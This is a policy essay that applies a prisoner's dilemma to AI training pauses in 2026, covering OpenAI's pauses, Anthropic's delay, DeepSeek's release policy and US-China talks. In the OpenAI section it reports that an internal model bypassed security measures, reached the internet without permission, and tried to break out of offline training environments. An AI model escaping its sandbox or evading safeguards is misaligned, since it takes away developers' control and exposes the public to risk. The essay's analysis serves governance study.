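Suppose that two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to pause AI training or continue. The numbers below are invented and show how much each side values each outcome:

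| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 points by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore gets 1 point more by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

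Neither side gains by continuing if the expected penalty for it is more than 1 point. With a penalty of 1.5, a side that continues while the other pauses gets 2.5 points, less than the 3 it would get by pausing too. If both continue, each gets −0.5, less than the 0 it would get by pausing alone. The actual punishment has to be heavier than the expected penalty if inspectors are likely to miss a violation.

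Fear of catastrophe can have the same effect. Suppose A believes that its own training adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost it 40 points. It then expects to lose 2 points by continuing, which is more than it gains. But pausing doesn't protect A from a disaster that B causes. If the danger is the same whether one side continues or both do, and each side expects to lose D points from it, A does better by pausing only if

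chance that B pauses × D > 1

When D is 2, A has to be more than 50% sure that B will pause before it pauses too, but when D is 10, a 10% chance is enough. A government that greatly fears a disaster can therefore pause even if it has little trust in its rival. A government that puts D below 1 will continue even if it is certain that its rival will pause.

Rivals can also react to cheating. If the numbers are points per month, a side that cheats in secret gets 1 extra point a month until the other side notices. If the pause then collapses, the cheater gets 1 point a month instead of 3, so six months of collapse cancel the 12 extra points from a year of secret cheating. That should deter a government that thinks ahead, unless it expects a year's head start to win the race for good.

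### Reasons to comply and reasons to defect

Real companies and governments value these outcomes differently, and some can hide a violation much more easily than others.

| Actor | Reason to comply | Gain from defecting | How visible defection is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | Fear of accidents and lawsuits, and rules that also bind rivals | Sales, and faster research with better models | Low for internal training, high for releases |
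| Close followers | The same fears, and a chance to catch up while the leaders wait | Taking the lead | Low for internal training, high for releases |
| Open-weight developers | Reputation, and pressure from their own government | Users, fame and investment | Total once the weights are public |
| US government | Fewer attacks and accidents | A larger military and economic lead | High for large data centres, low for secret projects |
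| Chinese government | Fewer attacks and accidents, and control at home | Catching up, and influence abroad | High for published weights, low for secret projects |
| Other states | Access to chips, models and markets | Investment from companies that want looser rules | High for large data centres |
| Criminals and terrorists | Almost none | Money or destruction | Low until an attack |

### OpenAI's pauses

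OpenAI held back its own models several times in 2026. In one case, it let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks and saw failures that its tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, then added tests and monitoring before restoring limited use.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, was likely to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's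 safety policy.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. According to Fortune, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so the company kept a promise that required a sacrifice.

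OpenAI stopped again in September, after an internal model bypassed security measures and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). It halted both training and testing of its strongest models and says this did real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's Chinese-language *Two AI Giants Call for Slower AI Development on the Same Day* (2026). By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume, using offline training environments that its own models had tried to break out of.

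OpenAI made some of this standing procedure in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. InfoQ's Chinese-language *I Really Hope Google Crushes Them* (2026) reports that under these rules OpenAI will pause internal training or delay a release when a model falls short of the company's safety standards, and that it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. A central system called Control Room can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the tasks also stop if Control Room fails.

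These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly because OpenAI announced them.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for slowing AI on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's proposal included a delay of at least six weeks to its own next frontier model, moving the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January.

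Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model to January so that it can protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety projects. Dario Amodei describes the delay as a precaution and says no incident prompted it. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Anthropic also postponed the release of some finished models and limited its own staff's use of another.

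Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, where Amodei thinks leading American companies are usually only a few months apart (ifanr, *Claude Delays New Model Training*, 2026, in Chinese). A company with a four-month lead would lose about a third of it by stopping completely for six weeks. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news (Parekh, *AI*, 2026, citing Reuters). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a company ends up with nothing if it briefly pauses alone, as it does in the game.

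Amodei also proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and a regulator could extend the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days, though it can still use the new model for safety research during that time.

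The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

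METR's team inside Anthropic could probably find out whether researchers used a new model too early. But the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and under a voluntary rule Anthropic decides which models those are.

Neither company is proposing anything like the treaty drafted at MIRI, which could halt frontier training for decades. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology can bring great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The companies have accepted delays of weeks or months, but this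 is little evidence of how they would respond to a halt of many years.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also weakened their commitments. OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework to say it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributes the change to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI said it would make any such adjustment cautiously. Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that unilateral promise in a new version in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

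In terms of the game, these companies used to promise to pause whatever the other side did, and now they promise to pause only if the other side does too. This protects a careful company from being left with 0 points. But it also lets one careless company release all the others from their promises, and each company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless enough to release it.

The November proposals are meant to turn such conditional promises into a joint one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that leading developers agree on a capability level that none will exceed until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring or safety. InfoQ reports that he would measure capability by perplexity, where lower scores mean better predictions. On the logarithmic scale he uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and later OpenAI models below 0.8. OpenAI's *People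 must remain in control of the future* argues more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing any frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The paper calls full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration.

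The law may not allow competitors to make such a deal. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for governments to "shift incentives" so that companies can slow down together. Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough, since a single company that abandons it could put everyone at risk. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

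InfoQ quotes David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that only large companies can afford. Sacks says Anthropic's draft bill counts any model trained with 10^25 operations as a frontier model, although today's leading models take about 10^27. A start-up that fine-tuned a large open-weight model might then have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei denies wanting to burden small companies. If Sacks is right, the rules would be unfair, but the leading laboratories would have another reason to comply.

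### Companies just behind the leaders

A follower might value a joint pause at 2 points instead of 3 if the pause would keep it in second place. Continuing alone would still be worth 4, so its gain from defecting would rise from 1 point to 2, and an expected penalty of 1.5 would no longer deter it when the leader paused.

Companies that are behind gain most when the leaders stop alone. Google, Meta or a Chinese company can use Anthropic's six weeks to catch up without breaking any promise. They can also start a large training run without outsiders noticing, because data centres already run day and night for other purposes.

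Amodei expects competition to also push companies toward safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. The spread of embedded evaluators offers some support for this, since OpenAI announced its own agreements about a month after METR's team started at Anthropic. But letting an evaluator in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that rivals copy a leader's speed as well as its safety practices.

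### The White House accord and the US government

The US government could make the leading AI companies and their followers stop at the same time. It showed its power in June 2026, when one letter from the Commerce Department ended every user's access to Fable 5. But its main policy on safety at the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and AI companies signed it on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei says the accord calls for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

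In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. In January, anyone will be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell how much the auditor can see. An audit also does not by itself slow a training run. The accord may help a future pause mainly by getting inspectors into the buildings where a violation would happen.

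The US government has a strong motive to prevent attacks on American hospitals and power stations. It also wants to stay ahead of China, and limiting only American companies would work against that. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, including tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

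American policy could also change soon after an agreement was made. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and notes growing calls for new restrictions. A foreign government negotiating with the United States would have to consider whether the next Congress or president would keep the deal. It would also want to know whether the deal covered the American military, whose computing is much harder to inspect than a commercial laboratory's.

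### Why China supports open weights

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the state encourages them. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) attribute this support to a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was therefore two years behind.

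Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models on their own hardware. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models, which matters because Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces can run the models offline on secret data, and no foreign provider can cut them off.

Some Chinese developers will withhold a model when that is profitable. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which earns money from cloud computing, offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an API, then went back to publishing its top weights with Qwen 3.8. Zhipu (Z.ai) has reasons to publish. Li Zixuan, a director there, has said that publishing a model brings fame, and that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service.

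The same policy gives equal weight to security. Xi's speech also asked for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing has not settled how to balance openness with control. He has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so the releases show that officials considered the risks acceptable.

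Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules. In May Chen Bing of Nankai University outlined three tiers at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would register it with the authorities.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only to a strictly limited group.

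Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. None of this is law, but Cheung and Wang cite a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

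Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing act, because the state already watches the platforms where they could reach a large audience. A major cyberattack using a Chinese model could prompt action, or a demonstration that a model had helped make a new pathogen. Even then, officials might ask for filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of closed weights. They may also expect the Americans, who are ahead, to meet new dangers first and give China time to react.

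In August Webster asked whether Beijing would allow the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Beijing has since let Moonshot publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches the restricted Mythos 5 in network attacks. It is not publicly known whether officials first asked Moonshot to weaken the model's ability to write exploits.

If China did adopt the tiers, they would probably do more to prevent terrorism than to prevent an arms race. A rule that keeps the most dangerous models inside China would make them harder for foreign terrorists to get, though China would lose some users abroad. The rule would not require Chinese companies to train weaker models.

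### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek became an unusual case of an open-weight developer with published conditions for withholding its weights. It assesses each new model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with others and assigns it a level, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out what each level requires:

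| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below DeepSeek's red lines, and approval by the committee |

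Before publishing any model, DeepSeek must test it without the filters that protect its hosted service, as an attacker would run it. Cheng Qian (2026) reports in the Chinese-language *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules* that, for L2 models, the company must favour protections that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from the management, safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to.

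The policy has a serious weakness because L1 and L2 depend on what other companies have published. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it would probably have counted as L2 for hacking under these rules, since it was the strongest open-weight model and newer OpenAI models were better. Now that it is public, DeepSeek could presumably treat a slightly weaker model as L1 and skip the extra conditions. The least cautious open-weight developer would then set the standard for DeepSeek. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models had the same problem.

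Outsiders can check part of this. DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of its test results with every model, and anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on the published weights. It also commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate one version of its V4 Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. But outsiders can't check the committee's deliberations. And by the time other researchers find a mistake, people will have downloaded the weights. The Chinese-language *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) doubts whether any AI company will strictly follow its own safety rules when they conflict with its commercial interests.

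### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents. Around a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It doesn't require either country to reduce AI training, so it is easy to accept and is weak evidence of whether either would accept a pause.

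An agreement to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists might be a realistic next step. Both governments are potential victims, and neither gains much military advantage if a criminal gang gets a better hacking tool. In the game, the gain from defecting would be well below 1 point, and defection would be obvious because the weights would be on the internet. China would have to give up some of the influence and free development work that its open models bring, and might ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

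A joint pause on training is much harder. If Liang's estimate is right and China is two years behind, its government may think a pause would make the American lead permanent. It could also suspect the motives of people who ask it to cooperate while trying to restrict its chips, as Amodei does. He sees the two as compatible, because a larger lead gives American companies more time for safety work. Chinese officials would reasonably object to slowing down to protect a lead that the other side intends to keep. They could use inspections to check whether Americans were complying, but that would not make the terms fairer.

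China's smaller supply of chips might also make a pause more attractive to it, if it expects to lose a race. A limit on only the largest training runs would constrain American companies first.

### Other states

Few other countries can train a frontier model, so most would give up little by promising not to. Violations would be fairly easy to spot, because training a model would take tens of thousands of imported chips and a large data centre. But these countries would be tempted to host companies that want to escape stricter rules elsewhere, since a small country could earn a good deal from one large data centre while most of the risk fell on other people.

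The Netherlands and Taiwan matter more, because the world's chip industry depends on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. They could help enforce a limit by controlling what those companies sell, but at a high cost to their own economies. They would probably want compensation, or at least assurance that no competitor would take the lost business.

Many developing countries care more about getting AI than about limiting it. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to narrow the gap in access. Cheung and Wang report that people now download Chinese open models more than American ones, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. A government that relies on free open models has a reason to oppose any rule that would stop the release of new ones. It would have more reason to agree if the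 rule came with cheap access to a hosted model.

### Criminals and terrorists

A terrorist group gains nothing from a joint pause and would not keep a promise to observe one. Someone planning a mass killing already faces life in prison or death, so an added penalty for using a banned model would hardly matter. A ransomware gang cares more about its profits and safety, so a real chance of arrest might deter it. In both cases, investigators often learn of the misuse only after an attack.

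Such groups can't train a frontier model, so what they can do depends on whether others comply. They need only one developer to publish a model with some dangerous skill, because anyone can then copy it. If ten developers could each publish such a model, and each independently has a 95% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60% (0.95^10).

A pause in frontier development depends less on every developer complying. If nine of the ten leading developers stopped, the tenth would have only its own chips and staff to work with, so AI would probably advance more slowly than if all ten continued.

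Webster points out that Anthropic found so many flaws using Mythos partly because it had security experts and a lot of computing power. An attacker who lacks both may gain less from the same weights, if published, than the test results suggest, at least until models need less skilled help.

### The claim that rivals would never comply

People who oppose a pause often argue that rivals would never comply, so anyone who stopped would simply lose. The events of 2026 contradict the strong form of this claim. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models at some cost, Anthropic delayed a major run without a law or a deal, and DeepSeek published conditions under which it would withhold its weights. But most of the restraint so far has been voluntary, and outsiders can verify only some of it:

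| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Company decisions, already carried out | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Company policy | Embedded evaluators may be able to confirm them |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days by law | Proposal | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Whether companies appoint auditors |
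| Chinese support for open weights | State policy | The weights that companies publish |
| Chinese three-tier control | Scholars' proposal | Nothing yet |
| DeepSeek's three levels | Company policy | Published test results and weights, but not internal approvals |

The weaker claim, that rivals would not comply with a long and costly pause, is still plausible. Every pause so far has lasted weeks or a few months, and no company is known to have permanently given up its place at the frontier. The companies also paused when their own models had frightened them or their safeguards were unfinished. A treaty would require them to stay paused even when they felt ready to continue.

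Nobody has tried an enforced agreement, so the record also can't show what rivals would do under one. A company that continues today faces no penalty and has no assurance that others will stop. The game predicts the least cooperation under these conditions. Some companies paused anyway, which suggests that fear of an accident, or of the lawsuits and regulation that would follow one, already influences their decisions.

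DeepSeek's policy will be seriously tested when the company has a model that clearly beats every open-weight rival at hacking or biology. Publishing the model would bring fame and customers, and most members of the committee that must approve the release are DeepSeek employees.
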